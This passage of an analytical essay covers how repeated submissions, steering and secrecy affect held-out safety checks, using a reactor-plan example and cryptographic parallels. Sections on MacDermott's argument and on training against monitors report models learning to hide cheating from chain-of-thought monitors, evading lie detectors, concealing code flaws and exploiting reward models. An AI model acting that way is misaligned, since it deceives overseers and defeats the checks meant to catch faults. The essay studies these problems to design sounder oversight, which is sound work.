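Neither explanation applies to someone who is trying to extract the answers. The worst-case limits have to cover that person, but Kaggle's data come mostly from people who had little reason to try, since the private part decided who won. An optimizer in a reactor search will use any pattern in the verdicts that raises its chance of a pass, without any intent to cheat. The AI agents that recovered individual test labels in Wen and colleagues' experiment behaved much more like the worst case than like a typical Kaggle team.

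Some current AI benchmarks also have much smaller test sets than Roelofs and colleagues recommend. By 2024, ARC Prize, an organisation that tests AI systems on puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). The organisers acknowledged a risk of overfitting. With 100 scores per task, the theory of reused test sets offers no useful guarantee, though this doesn't show that overfitting occurred.

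Language models can also overfit to a test without receiving any scores. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) reviews evidence that models have seen benchmark questions during training and can memorise them. A submission budget limits only what the searcher learns from the checker's answers, so it doesn't protect a test the searcher has already seen.

If the check runs in a simulator, the good record of large test sets gives the reactor engineers little reason to relax the budget, because planning for the worst case takes little extra computation. Going from 100 allowed submissions to 10,000 adds 458 conditions to each test. In a real trial at one batch a day, a single plan would need more than two years to get through 757 batches, so the engineers could make very few submissions, however many the theorem allows.

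## How many resubmissions a check survives when the checking model is itself wrong

The Generic Holdout theorem multiplies the submission budget by p, the highest probability with which any unsafe plan passes. If chance is the checker's only source of error, adding test conditions brings p down towards zero. But if the checker's model of the reactor is wrong, some unsafe plans pass no matter how many test conditions the engineers add. Then p is close to 100%, and the theorem guarantees almost nothing, even for a single submission.

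If the checker, like the search model, assumes a clean cooling jacket, it puts Plan A's overheating rate at 0.2% instead of 3%. Plan A then has a 55% chance of passing 299 simulated conditions. With 10,000 conditions, the engineers could allow up to 83 overheatings and still keep the risk of passing a plan by chance below 5% when its simulated rate is 1% or more. Plan A would then be practically certain to pass, because the extra trials only confirm that its simulated rate is under 1%.

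A stricter rule doesn't solve this. If the engineers allowed no overheating in 10,000 simulated conditions, they would reject plan A, but also almost every safe plan. An unsafe plan that never overheats in the simulator would still pass.

More elaborate guarantees for reused tests have the same limit. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves and test each modification on the same tasks. The method guarantees, with a probability the user chooses, that every modification it accepts is a real improvement. The proof assumes that the test tasks are a random sample of the tasks the system will face, and a simulator with the wrong physics can't supply such a sample.

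The engineers can still work with an average over plans. Suppose that 2% of the unsafe plans that the search produces pass the check. If every submitted plan is unsafe, and each is an independent draw from the search, the probability that at least one of s submissions passes is

1 − 0.98ˢ.

If each bad plan submitted has an independent 2% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 18% after ten submissions, 51% after 35 and 87% after 100. Extra conditions don't reduce this risk as they would with chance errors, so the engineers have to lower the false-pass rate or allow fewer submissions.

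The formula holds only if the draws are independent. If the ten plans are near copies, they pass or fail together, and the risk stays close to 2%. The risk can also be far higher than 18% if the searcher revises successive plans to get closer to passing.

### Redrawing and steering

A searcher that redraws blindly discards each rejected plan and draws another from the same process, so every unsafe plan it submits has the same 2% chance of passing.

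A searcher that steers uses the rejected plan, or what it learned from the rejection, to find a plan more likely to pass. Suppose it takes a rejected plan that relies on late cooling and slightly changes its coolant flow. The new plan is still unsafe for the same reason, but the checker may now pass it. If one in five such edits changes the verdict without removing the fault, ten edits produce a false pass with probability 89%, even though the checker and the number of submissions are the same as before.

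A searcher can steer with only a "fail" as feedback, because it can respond to each one by trying another edit. These edits stay close to a plan that is known to be unsafe.

An edit can also remove the fault. Which outcome is more common depends on whether a real repair is easier to find than a way around the check, and the evidence is mixed. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) tested programs for robot tasks in a 100-trial exam, separate from the practice layouts. The exam allowed no safety aborts, such as the robot leaving its workspace. In one case, repeated edits based on the practice results cut the aborts from 36 to 4 per 128 layouts but never eliminated them all. Three programs developed this way still aborted 8, 5 and 3 times in their exams.

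The edits made the programs safer, and the exam caught the remaining problems. If similar edits had made the programs safer still, the exam would have been less reliable. A program that aborts in 1% of trials passes a 100-trial exam 37% of the time, and would pass at least one of three such exams on fresh layouts about 75% of the time.

### MacDermott's argument

AI safety researchers have argued over the same distinction. They call an AI system aligned if it pursues the goals its developers intend, and misaligned if it doesn't. A developer with a test for misalignment could penalise the system during training whenever it fails, or could save the test for the end and discard systems that fail. It is tempting to see the second as a milder form of the first. Matt MacDermott argued in March 2025 that they are very different, and *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 post about which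 tests developers should train on, takes up his argument. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers.)

MacDermott supposes that a developer has a list of training ideas, 10% of which produce aligned systems, and a test that is right 90% of the time for both aligned and misaligned systems. MacDermott also supposes that a small change can turn any misaligned system that fails the test into one that passes but is still misaligned.

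Suppose the developer saves the test for the end. Out of 100 ideas, 10 produce aligned systems and 90 produce misaligned ones, and 9 systems from each group pass the test. If the developer tries new ideas until a system passes, that system therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned.

If the developer trains against the test, the training process can make the small change. Systems that would have failed then pass without becoming aligned, and about 10% of the passing systems are aligned, the same as with no test.

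MacDermott illustrates this with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. One stops passers-by and asks them to translate a sentence. The other puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, and the first person to see it looks up the translation.

The 50% follows from the assumptions by Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect has been observed. The 10% is a judgment about how training would behave, as MacDermott acknowledges. He also points out that developers usually look at the test scores of earlier attempts when deciding what to try next, which is a mild form of steering rather than blind redrawing.

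For blind redrawing, Bayes' rule takes a simple form. If safe plans pass with probability t and unsafe ones with probability q, then

odds that a passing plan is safe = odds that a submitted plan is safe × t/q.

In MacDermott's example, prior odds of alignment of 1 to 9, multiplied by 0.9/0.1, give odds of 1 to 1 after a pass. He accepts that the result can be much worse. If only 1% of ideas are good and aligned systems are only twice as likely to pass, a system that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. Blind redrawing doesn't weaken the test, but a pass in this case provides little evidence of alignment even on the first draw.

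*The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) considers a developer who has 1,000 flawed models for every 10 good ones and wants 99% of the models that pass to be good. Flawed models must then pass at no more than about one ten-thousandth of the rate of good ones. This result applies to a candidate drawn before testing, not to a winner picked afterwards from those that passed.

### When training on the test can pay

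A reply to MacDermott accepted the formula but argued that training can change every quantity in it. Training on the test usually lowers t/q, because more misaligned systems learn to pass, but it may also raise the share of systems that are aligned. Suppose it raises this share from 10% to 60% and every system then passes, making the test useless. The developer still has a 60% chance of an aligned system, compared with 50% from redrawing. If the share had risen only to 30%, redrawing would have been better.

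The reply suggests that a test may be more useful early in training, when a system is too weak to fake a pass and its goals are still forming. Cost also matters. In MacDermott's example only 18% of systems pass, so the developer has to train five or six on average, and few organisations could afford that if each cost billions of dollars.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* collects experimental evidence for and against such training. OpenAI penalised a model during training whenever a monitor found signs in its reasoning that it was cheating on programming tasks, and the model learned to cheat without making it obvious in its reasoning. FAR, a research organisation, trained models using a lie detector. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, the models learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. They lied less than 25% of the time when the detector caught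 more than about 80%, or when the training kept them close to an honest starting model.

Anthropic trained a model to hide flaws in code from two monitors, one that read the code and one that also read the model's reasoning. The model used its reasoning to get past either monitor alone, but this didn't work against both together. These results suggest that steering against strong and varied tests sometimes produces the intended behaviour. Researchers could only find that out by using evidence the training had not optimised, such as which answers were lies.

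The post concludes that developers should probably train on some tests and keep others for evaluation, much as the reactor engineers use one simulator to search for a plan and keep the other to check it.

The reply's preferred use for a good test is to try out ideas on runs the developer plans to discard, and drop the ideas that do badly. This can work well against chance errors. But if the test has a systematic blind spot for one idea, every run of that idea will pass, and the developer will pick it because of the blind spot.

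### When plans succeed or fail together

MacDermott's calculation gives each idea an independent 10% chance of working. A commenter objected that ideas are likely to succeed or fail together. Alignment may be easy, so that many ideas work, or hard, so that almost none do. The ideas also come from the same community, and often the same people.

Cooling plans can be linked in the same way. Suppose the engineers think the reactor's pump is equally likely to be strong enough for the reaction or too weak. If it is strong enough, half of the plans that the search produces are safe, and otherwise none are. The checker passes 90% of safe plans and 10% of unsafe ones, and each rejection leads to a blind redraw.

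With a strong pump, a submission passes with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. With a weak pump, it passes with probability 0.1. If the first plan passes, the probability that it is safe is

0.45 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 75%.

Now suppose that the checker rejects five plans and passes the sixth. Five rejections in a row have probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%, with a strong pump and 0.9⁵, or about 59%, with a weak one. The probability that the sixth plan is safe is

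(0.5⁵ × 0.45) / (0.5⁵ × 0.5 + 0.9⁵ × 0.1) ≈ 19%.

| Rejections before the pass | Chance of a strong pump, just before the pass | Chance that the passing plan is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% |
| 1 | 36% | 66% |
| 2 | 24% | 55% |
| 3 | 15% | 42% |
| 5 | 5% | 19% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 1% |

If a quarter of all plans were safe and each draw were independent, a passing plan would have a 75% chance of being safe after any number of rejections. In the linked case, rejections lower the chance that a passing plan is safe, because they make a strong pump less likely, and with a weak pump every pass is false. The checker's accuracy doesn't change. With a strong pump, 90% of passing plans are safe, whether they pass on the first try or the eleventh.

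A better checker slows the decline but doesn't stop it. If the checker passed only 2% of unsafe plans, a plan that passed on the first try would have a 94% chance of being safe, while one that passed after five rejections would have about a 53% chance.

Testing is still useful. Even with a strong pump, half the plans are unsafe, and the check removes most of them. But an operator who sees only the final pass, and not the five rejections before it, will trust the plan far too much.

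Engineers who certify safety-critical software face a similar choice when a program fails a test and its developers repair it. They could restart the count of successful tests from zero. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, describe a more cautious rule from Littlewood and Wright, under which engineers keep the failure on record and assume that the repair changed nothing. In one example, engineers want about 99% confidence that the program will handle its next 46 demands. This requires 4,602 test demands if the program has never failed, 9,229 in total if it has failed once, and 13,855 if it has failed twice.

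Salako and Muhammad also consider an assessor who will state only a few rough beliefs about the program in advance and assumes the worst about everything else. For some such beliefs, no later run of successes, however long, can make up for a single failure.

### Setting and enforcing a budget

The engineers should therefore record every rejection and take it into account when they interpret a pass. In the pump example, if they wanted an accepted plan to have at least a 50% chance of being safe, they would have to stop after three submissions, because a plan that passes on the fourth has less than a 50% chance. For a dangerous reactor, 50% is far too low, and this checker would not be good enough even on the first submission.

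How much a rejection should count depends on how often the checker rejects safe plans. Suppose the checker is so strict that it passes only 17% of safe plans and 2% of unsafe ones. A plan that passes on the first try then has a 74% chance of being safe, and one that passes after five rejections still has a 68% chance, because the checker rejects most plans, whether safe or unsafe. The starting probabilities are also guesses, and engineers who start out thinking a weak pump is almost impossible will hardly change their minds after five rejections. The record of rejections also doesn't help if it is incomplete, which can happen when a design team tests its plans on a private copy of the checker and submits only the one that passes.

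Counting past rejections can also be too harsh. If the plant installs a stronger pump, rejections from before the change are weak evidence about the new plans. The design team shouldn't decide alone which changes are large enough to justify restarting the count.

#### The size of the budget

The engineers can set the budget from the false-pass rate. If q is the rate and they accept a 5% risk of a false acceptance even when every submitted plan is unsafe, the largest budget is the largest whole number s with

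1 − (1 − q)ˢ ≤ 0.05.

They don't know q, but they can test the checker on plans from the search that are known from other evidence to be unsafe. The last column gives the number of these plans the checker would have to reject, without passing any, to show with 95% confidence that q is below the stated rate.

| False-pass rate | Submissions allowed | Known unsafe plans needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 59 |
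| 2% | 2 | 149 |
| 1% | 5 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 51 | 2,995 |

Each further submission requires about 58 more known unsafe plans. With systematic error, the evidence about the checker therefore has to grow in proportion to the submission budget, whereas the test had to grow only with the budget's logarithm when chance was the only source of error. Even 59 known unsafe plans would be hard to collect safely for the reactor, so it may be possible to allow only one submission, or none.

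Standards that also account for how rare good candidates are can require much more testing. Pollanen considers a developer choosing from 20 possible pass rules for a set of release tests, with 100 flawed models for every good one and a target of 99%. If the tests pass at least 30% of good models, the developer would need about 221,000 flawed models to certify the tests, and the tests must reject all of them.

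The accuracy of a budget based on an estimated rate depends on the accuracy of the estimate. In another of Pollanen's examples, a team screens 500 versions of a model with 12 tests and expects 0.4 flawed versions to pass all 12, assuming that errors in the tests have a correlation of 0.2. If the correlation is really 0.4, the expected number is 4.3. Shared errors between the search model and the checker can distort the estimate in the same way, especially if the known unsafe plans came from a weaker search than the current one. The formula also assumes that each new plan is drawn without using the results of earlier checks.

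#### Edits of a rejected plan

An edited version of a rejected plan should therefore count as steering, and the budget in the table doesn't cover it. The engineers could require the searcher to restart from before it chose the rejected plan's basic approach, or they could send edited plans to a different checker. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* similarly argues that after a failed evaluation in AI training, the chance of success on the next try depends partly on how far back the developer restarts training and how much the evaluation revealed about what went wrong.

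Some experimental evidence supports going back. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly edit programs that check whether a user has permission for an action. For 42 programs that had become unsafe, they compared editing the unsafe version with editing the correct original. Editing the original restored safety more often, though how much more often depended on which model did the editing. The tasks were small, and the researchers had a correct original to return to, which the reactor engineers may not have.

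AI developers sometimes limit the amount of steering instead. A post that Westover and Khandelwal helped write for the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research discusses training against a reward model, which is a model that scores another model's outputs. Developers limit the number of training steps because longer training leads to exploiting flaws in the reward model. This caps the damage, but the 2% formula can't give the right number of steps, because each step makes the next one more likely to exploit a flaw.

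The boundary between an edit and a new plan is hard to define. A searcher that restarts with the same program and search model may produce almost the same plan, with the same fault. The rule also penalises honest repairs. If an engineer discovers that plan A fails because of deposits on the jacket and changes the plan to start cooling earlier, the result is an edit of a rejected plan, but it is probably the best plan available. The engineers might allow such an edit if someone can explain the fault from evidence outside the check and show that the edit removes it. Someone else should check that evidence, because a designer who badly wants a pass can usually produce an explanation.

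#### Refusal

When the budget runs out, the process should end without a new plan, and the plant should use its safe default. Similarly, if no pass rule meets the target, Pollanen's procedure reports that the target is infeasible instead of falling back on the strictest rule.

Refusing new plans does not remove an unsafe one already in use. Zhang and colleagues had two language models each propose repairs for the 42 failed programs. In 14 cases, the tests rejected the failed program and both of its proposed repairs. A rule that kept the current program whenever nothing passed left the unsafe program in use in all 14 cases, while a rule that reverted to the original program restored safety in all of them.

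The default can also become unsafe. Zhang and colleagues changed how permissions worked partway through some runs, which made programs that had passed every earlier test unsafe. When programs were selected using old scores, an unsafe one stayed in use in 22 of 48 runs, although the archive held a correct alternative each time. They therefore recommend testing a fallback under current conditions and pausing if nothing passes. Similarly, the good record of the reactor's existing cooling plan may date from when the jacket was clean.

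Managers may also respond to a refusal by buying another checker and starting a new submission budget. This is reasonable if the new checker makes different errors. If it also simulates a clean jacket, it will probably pass many of the same unsafe plans, so submissions to the old checker should still count against the budget.

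## Whether the check may depend on secrecy: Kerckhoffs's principle

A submission budget limits what the searcher can learn from verdicts. It gives no protection if the searcher gets a copy of the checker, because the searcher can then test plans privately and without limit, and submit only one that passes. A held-out check therefore depends on keeping something from the searcher. Cryptographers have long argued about which secrets a system can safely depend on, and most now accept Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

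### Kerckhoffs and Shannon

The principle dates from 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* listed six requirements for a cipher that an army could use indefinitely. One is that the system must not need to be secret, so that it can fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Another is that users must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like.

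Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean hiding the tables, dictionaries and machines that a cipher uses, not the key. The French army of his day used a code dictionary, a book that lists groups of numbers or letters to replace words and phrases. Kerckhoffs objected that if many officers held such a book, any battle could expose it, however loyal they were. He wanted the army to accept only a method that its schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries could copy.

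Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) makes the same assumption in a mathematical theory of ciphers, that "the enemy knows the system being used". Shannon called this assumption pessimistic and therefore safe, and realistic in the long run, because a designer must expect the enemy to discover the system eventually.

A system may depend on a secret key because a key has three properties that a design usually lacks, even though an enemy might steal either one.

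- It is random. A key of 128 random bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ equally likely values, and no amount of expertise helps an enemy guess which one it is. A design comes from reasoning that other experts can repeat.
- It is small, so its users can pass it on separately and few people need to hold it.
- It is cheap to replace. If somebody steals a key, the users can generate another in seconds, whereas a new design may take years.

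Gantmann and Akhawe point out in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that people who quote the principle often forget the part about changing the key. Kerckhoffs thought it essential that users could change the key, but he also called this a deceptive advantage that an army shouldn't count on during a long campaign.

Kerckhoffs did not apply his requirements to a few people exchanging letters for a short time. He wrote that they can choose among many ingenious methods. A small team that builds a checker, uses it once and throws it away is in much the same position. The reactor engineers are closer to an army, because they would probably want to use an expensive simulator for years, and more people would work on it every year.

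### Which parts of a checker can serve as a key

The reactor checker consists of a pass rule, a generator that draws operating conditions, the 299 conditions drawn for a particular test, and a simulator that predicts whether the reactor overheats in each one. Held-out batch records could replace the generator.

The 299 conditions qualify as a key because they are random and small. At 30 bits per condition, the whole list takes about 9,000 bits, or roughly one kilobyte. A standard program can also generate the list from a random 128-bit seed. If the list leaks, the engineers can draw another one with little effort.

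Suppose the engineers publish the simulator, the generator and everything else except the 299 test conditions. If they draw those conditions independently of the plan, the plan's chance of passing is still (1 − p)²⁹⁹, where p is the share of conditions in which it overheats, weighted by how often the generator draws them. Even with the generator's full code and unlimited computing power, the searcher can raise this chance only by lowering p, which means making the plan overheat less often in general. The 5% limit for unsafe plans therefore still holds. It would fail only if the searcher knew the 299 conditions and could patch the plan for each one.

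A hand-built simulator isn't the kind of secret Kerckhoffs's principle allows, because it may take a team many months to replace and all the engineers who maintain it need access. A searcher can also guess much of its content, because simulators of the same reactor rely on the same textbooks and often the same plant data. The searcher may be able to guess its faults too, since the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment made some of the same mistakes without talking to each other.

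Shannon made this more exact by defining a secrecy system as a family of possible operations, from which the key picks one. The system's secrecy comes only from the range of operations the key might have picked, so a system with a single possible key has none.

Shannon's way of measuring uncertainty about a cipher also applies to a searcher who has never seen the checker. If the enemy doesn't know which type of cipher is in use, Shannon treats the type as part of the key, with the probabilities the enemy would assign to each type. Suppose a well-informed searcher thinks the checker is one of eight existing simulators, all equally likely. The checker's identity then contributes three bits of uncertainty, compared with 128 from the seed. The searcher also doesn't need to identify the simulator, because it can look for a plan that passes in all eight. If they all assume a clean cooling jacket,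 an unsafe plan that passes in all of them may be easy to find.

Held-out records are a mixed case. The engineers can choose at random which past batches to hold back, and the list of batch numbers is short. But the plant has run a limited number of batches, and once the searcher has seen the ones held back, the engineers must wait for new batches before testing anything again.

### What a fresh draw does not protect

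Publishing the simulator gives the searcher a second model to search against. Drawing fresh test conditions stops the searcher from fitting a plan to particular ones, but it can't correct an error in the simulator or the generator, and anyone can now search for plans that benefit from that error.

Plan A already has a 55% chance of passing 299 draws in a simulator that assumes a clean jacket. A searcher who can query the published simulator may find another late-cooling plan that never overheats there. Its p would be zero, so it would pass every draw, and replacing the key would not help the engineers catch it. The 2% false-pass rate used for the submission budgets assumed that the search never used the checker. With a published simulator, that rate could approach 100%.

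The engineers can reduce this problem by making uncertain physics part of the draw. Suppose the generator also draws the thickness of the deposits on the cooling jacket, and makes them thick in a fifth of the conditions. If plan A overheats in 14% of those conditions, its overall overheating rate in the test rises to about 3%, and its chance of passing falls from 55% to about one in 9,000. A searcher who knows about the deposits can respond only by designing plans that cope with them, which is what the engineers want. But this works only for faults that someone has thought of. The proportion of conditions with thick deposits is also a guess, and if it is too low, some unsafe plans will pass.

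A published simulator can still work as a held-out checker if the search doesn't use it. An optimization program that has access only to the search model can't exploit a different simulator, even if anyone can download that simulator's code. The check depends on keeping information about the checker out of the search. Secrecy is one way to do this, but restricting the program's access is often simpler. Access is harder to restrict for an outside design team, because the reactor engineers can't see what the team runs on its own computers.

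### One-time message authentication

A check that uses a fresh secret once is closely related to a method of message authentication in cryptography. In *New hash functions and their use in authentication and set equality*, Wegman and Carter (1981) used random hash functions to let a receiver detect messages that an enemy has forged or altered. The sender and the receiver share a secret key that determines which function they use from a published family. The sender applies the function to the message and attaches the result, called a tag. The receiver applies the same function to the message received and accepts it only if the result matches the tag.

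Suppose the control room sends the reactor a valve setting, a whole number from 0 to 100, over a line that an intruder can read and alter. The key is two random numbers, a and b, each from 0 to 100. The tag for a setting x is the remainder when ax + b is divided by 101.

With a = 17 and b = 56, a setting of 5 gets the tag 40, because 17 × 5 + 56 = 141, which leaves a remainder of 40 when divided by 101. The intruder sees this setting and tag and wants to replace the setting with 6. The right tag for 6 is 40 + a, minus 101 if the sum is over 100. But a could still be any number from 0 to 100, because each value of a has exactly one b that gives 5 the tag 40. All 101 tags are therefore equally likely for the new setting, and the forgery succeeds with probability 1/101.

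The family works because it is strongly universal, which means that for any two different messages, a random key makes every pair of tags equally likely. Rogaway uses this property in *Bucket Hashing and its Application to Fast Message Authentication*. With any such family, an enemy who has seen one tagged message has a 1 in N chance of forging another, where N is the number of possible tags. With 20-bit tags, this is about one in a million.

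Brassard, in *On Computationally Secure Authentication Tags Requiring Short Secret Shared Keys*, notes that the bound applies even to an enemy with infinite computing power, and that no message "just happens" to be easy to forge. The reactor check has the same kind of guarantee if its simulator is right. If the simulator is wrong, the unsafe plans that pass under nearly every draw are like messages that an enemy could forge under almost any key. Engineers can prove that a strongly universal hash family has no such messages, because it is pure arithmetic, but they can't prove the equivalent for a model of a reactor.

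The key in the valve example is secure for only one message. If the intruder also sees that the setting 6 has the tag 57, subtracting 40 gives a = 17, and b follows. In Wegman and Carter's scheme, the sender can use the same secret hash function for many messages by adding fresh random bits to hide each tag. Brassard puts the key length needed for n messages, each with a forgery probability of p, at essentially n log(1/p). If p is one in a million, this is about 20 bits per message. Similarly, once the engineers reveal a test condition, they can't use it as a secret check again.

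#### What rejected attempts add

An intruder whose forgery fails can try again. In the valve example, each rejected tag rules out one value of a. The next attempt then succeeds with probability 1/100, the one after that with probability 1/99, and so on. The probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is

1 − (100/101) × (99/100) × … × (91/92) = 10/101.

This is ten times the probability for one attempt, so a rejection helps the intruder only by ruling out one possibility. The Generic Holdout theorem gives a limit of the same form for a searcher who stops at the first pass.

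Safavi-Naini and Wild (2005), in *Bounds on authentication systems in query mode*, analysed two versions of this contest. In one, the enemy first asks the receiver whether various messages are valid and then must produce a forgery. In the other, the enemy wins as soon as the receiver accepts anything, like a searcher with a submission budget. Tonien, Safavi-Naini and Wild (2011), in *On "the power of verification queries" in unconditionally secure message authentication*, later proved a relationship between an enemy's chances with a given number of queries and with none. Cryptographers had widely believed that this relationship held, but had only recently proved it for systems whose security depends on the enemy having limited computing power.

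Rejections can sometimes do more damage. Jiang (2025) describes an otherwise secure scheme for authenticating quantum messages that becomes completely insecure if the enemy can ask whether a forgery is valid. The attack needs only the answers "valid" and "invalid". So a checker that is safe for one submission may not be safe for several, even if it never explains its verdicts. Somebody has to work out what repeated verdicts reveal about each checker.

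### Drawing the test after the plan is frozen

If the searcher learns the test conditions only after freezing its plan, it can't adapt the plan to them. The conditions therefore need to stay secret only until the searcher submits the plan. The engineers can also wait until then to choose the conditions, so that nobody has a secret to leak.

1. The engineers publish the pass rule and the generator, and name a public source of random numbers that they will use at a stated time. It could be a lottery draw, or a service that publishes new random numbers at regular intervals.
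2. Before that time, the searcher submits the plan's hash, which fixes the plan without revealing it.
3. The source publishes its number. The engineers combine it with the plan's hash to make a seed, and the generator turns the seed into 299 conditions.
4. The searcher reveals the plan, and the engineers check that it matches the hash and run the test.

If the simulator is also public, anyone can repeat the test and confirm the verdict. No engineer can pick the conditions to make a plan pass or fail. The engineers can also publish every condition in which the plan overheated, since they will never use those conditions again.

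The random number has to come after the freeze, and the searcher must have no influence over it. If the engineers made the seed from the plan's hash alone, the searcher could work out the test conditions for any plan in advance. It could change a digit that makes no real difference, such as the fifth decimal place of the coolant flow, and get a new hash and a completely new draw. A plan that overheats in 1% of conditions passes about one draw in 20, so a searcher that tried 90 such versions would have a 99% chance of finding one that passes. If the searcher sees the draw and then refuses to reveal the plan, the engineers should count that as a rejection.

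Each submission also needs its own draw of test conditions. In Kerckhoffs's time, some officers argued that a military order needs to stay secret for only three or four hours, so a cipher that takes that long to break is good enough. Kerckhoffs replied that many messages stay important for longer, and that once the enemy has found a key, they can immediately read every later message that uses it. Reusing test conditions after they become public would similarly compromise every later check that uses them.

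This method suits a simulator, which can run any number of new conditions. It doesn't suit a test whose questions need months of work from experts, or one based on a limited stock of plant records. A real trial has some of the same protection without any special procedure, because nobody knows exactly how warm the river that supplies the cooling water will be next month. But the searcher may know that the engineers plan to clean the jacket just before the trial.

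### Private and public coins

Some tests seem to need a secret even after the other side has committed itself. Computer scientists have studied whether secrecy is needed in interactive proofs, in which a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier with limited power that a statement is true. The verifier may toss coins to choose its questions. The prover never sees the tosses of private coins, but it sees each toss of a public coin as soon as the verifier makes it.

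The following proof seems to need private coins. A prover claims that two networks of numbered points joined by lines are different, meaning that no renumbering of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the networks, renumbers its points at random, and asks the prover which one it was. The prover can always tell if the claim is true but can only guess if it is false, so ten rounds expose a false claim with probability 99.9%. A prover who saw the coin could answer correctly every time even if the claim were false.

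In *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems*, Goldwasser and Sipser (1986) nevertheless proved that every statement with a private-coin proof also has a public-coin proof. In *On Round Complexity and Randomness Complexity in Interactive Proofs*, Leshkowitz (2017) explains that the verifier can ask random questions "which hide nothing" instead of clever questions that conceal something. The public-coin proof needs at most two more rounds than the private-coin one.

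The proof changes the claim that the verifier tests. For the two networks, the verifier can test the size of the collection of differently numbered networks made by renumbering either one. If each network has n points and no symmetries, the collection contains 2 × n! networks when the two are really different and n! when they are not. The verifier draws a random hash function and a random target value and shows both to the prover. The prover must produce a network from the collection that the function maps to the target, along with the renumbering that made it. If there are many more possible hash values than networks in the collection, a prover with the larger collection succeeds about twice as often. After enough repetitions, the verifier can tell which case it is in.

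Seeing the hash function doesn't help a dishonest prover, because the two networks determined the collection before the verifier drew the function. For the same reason, a searcher gains nothing from seeing the test conditions after freezing a plan.

The theorem applies to a checker only if the checker uses a different test, rather than just publishing the coins of the old one, and has reasonably large amounts of time and memory. Gezer and Say (2023) show in *Finite state verifiers with both private and public coins* that when a verifier's memory is fixed regardless of input length, even a fixed number of private coins makes more statements provable. The conversion also narrows the gap between true and false claims. In Goldwasser and Sipser's method, each round can reduce the gap by a factor proportional to the length of the input. Leshkowitz reduces this to a constant factor per round and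 proves that some such loss is unavoidable with that approach.

The most important condition for the reactor is that the verifier can correctly check the prover's answers. In the network proof, the verifier only has to follow a renumbering and calculate a hash. A public draw can test the equally exact claim that a plan overheats in under 1% of a particular simulator's conditions. But the claim that the plan is safe in the plant is less exact, and the theorem gives no way to replace a secret simulator with a public one that is equally hard to exploit.

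### Secrecy as an extra layer

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, security shouldn't depend on a secret design, but the engineers don't have to publish the design. Citizendium's *Kerckhoffs' Principle* quotes the security researcher Steven Bellovin as saying that a designer should assume the enemy knows the system in detail, but that there is then nothing wrong with also trying to keep it secret. Secrecy gives an attacker one more obstacle. For example, British codebreakers had difficulty attacking the German Enigma machine partly because they didn't know how its keyboard was wired to its rotors, although this wiring wasn't part of the key.

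The argument for secrecy is stronger for a world model than for a cipher. Kerckhoffs agreed that, under his requirements, a cipher with a public design could not be mathematically unbreakable, but he was confident that one could be unbreakable in practice. Nobody can promise that a reactor simulator's errors will be too small to exploit. If a determined search could exploit faults in every available simulator, keeping the simulator secret may be the only protection short of a real trial.

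The searcher may also be much less resourceful than Kerckhoffs's enemy, who could bribe staff or steal equipment. An ordinary optimization program uses only the information it receives, so a simulator kept on a separate computer is probably secret enough. That separation is less likely to be enough against a design team under pressure to get a plan approved, or a capable AI agent with access to the company's network.

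The first argument against secrecy is that it limits review. Kerckhoffs believed that officers would keep making blunders with even the best ciphers until they had studied how to break them. He tells of a coded dispatch that reached the French War Ministry during the Russo-Turkish war, when the head of the cipher office was away. The minister didn't have the key, so he asked a staff officer to try without it, and the officer read the dispatch within a few hours. The ministry had evidently not known how weak its own cipher was. A secret simulator can likewise be wrong for years without anyone noticing. If it were published, an engineer from another plant might ask why it leaves out deposits in the cooling jacket.

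This argument is weaker for simulators than for ciphers. When outsiders find a flaw in a cipher, its designers can repair it or choose another. Engineers can also add the missing deposits if outsiders find them, but the simulator will still have other faults, and more people can now search for plans that exploit those. One compromise is to have outside experts review the simulator in confidence, as long as they don't also design plans for it. Each reviewer could reveal something, but a few reviewers are easier to keep track of than the general public.

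Secrecy also makes it harder to challenge a verdict. A design team whose plan fails can't check whether the secret simulator was wrong, and outsiders can't check whether the engineers favoured a particular team. If the simulator leaks, the engineers may never find out. An army notices when it loses a code book in battle, but someone can copy a file and leave the original in place.

It seems sensible to publish the pass rule and draw the conditions after submission whether or not the simulator is secret, since the engineers lose almost nothing. They can then keep the simulator private as an extra obstacle, without relying on its secrecy when they calculate the guarantee.

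### If the checker were published tomorrow

The engineers can test how far they depend on secrecy by asking how useful the check would be if somebody published the checker. The answer differs between parts of the check.

| Part of the checker | Value after publication | What it takes to restore the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rule | Unchanged | Nothing, since it needs no secrecy |
| Conditions drawn before submission | None | A new draw, which takes seconds |
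| Held-out batch records | Little or none | Months of new batches |
| Second simulator | Possibly none against a searcher who exploits its errors | A new simulator with different errors |
| Real trial in the plant | Almost unchanged, if its conditions are representative | Nothing, apart from any details of timing or preparation |

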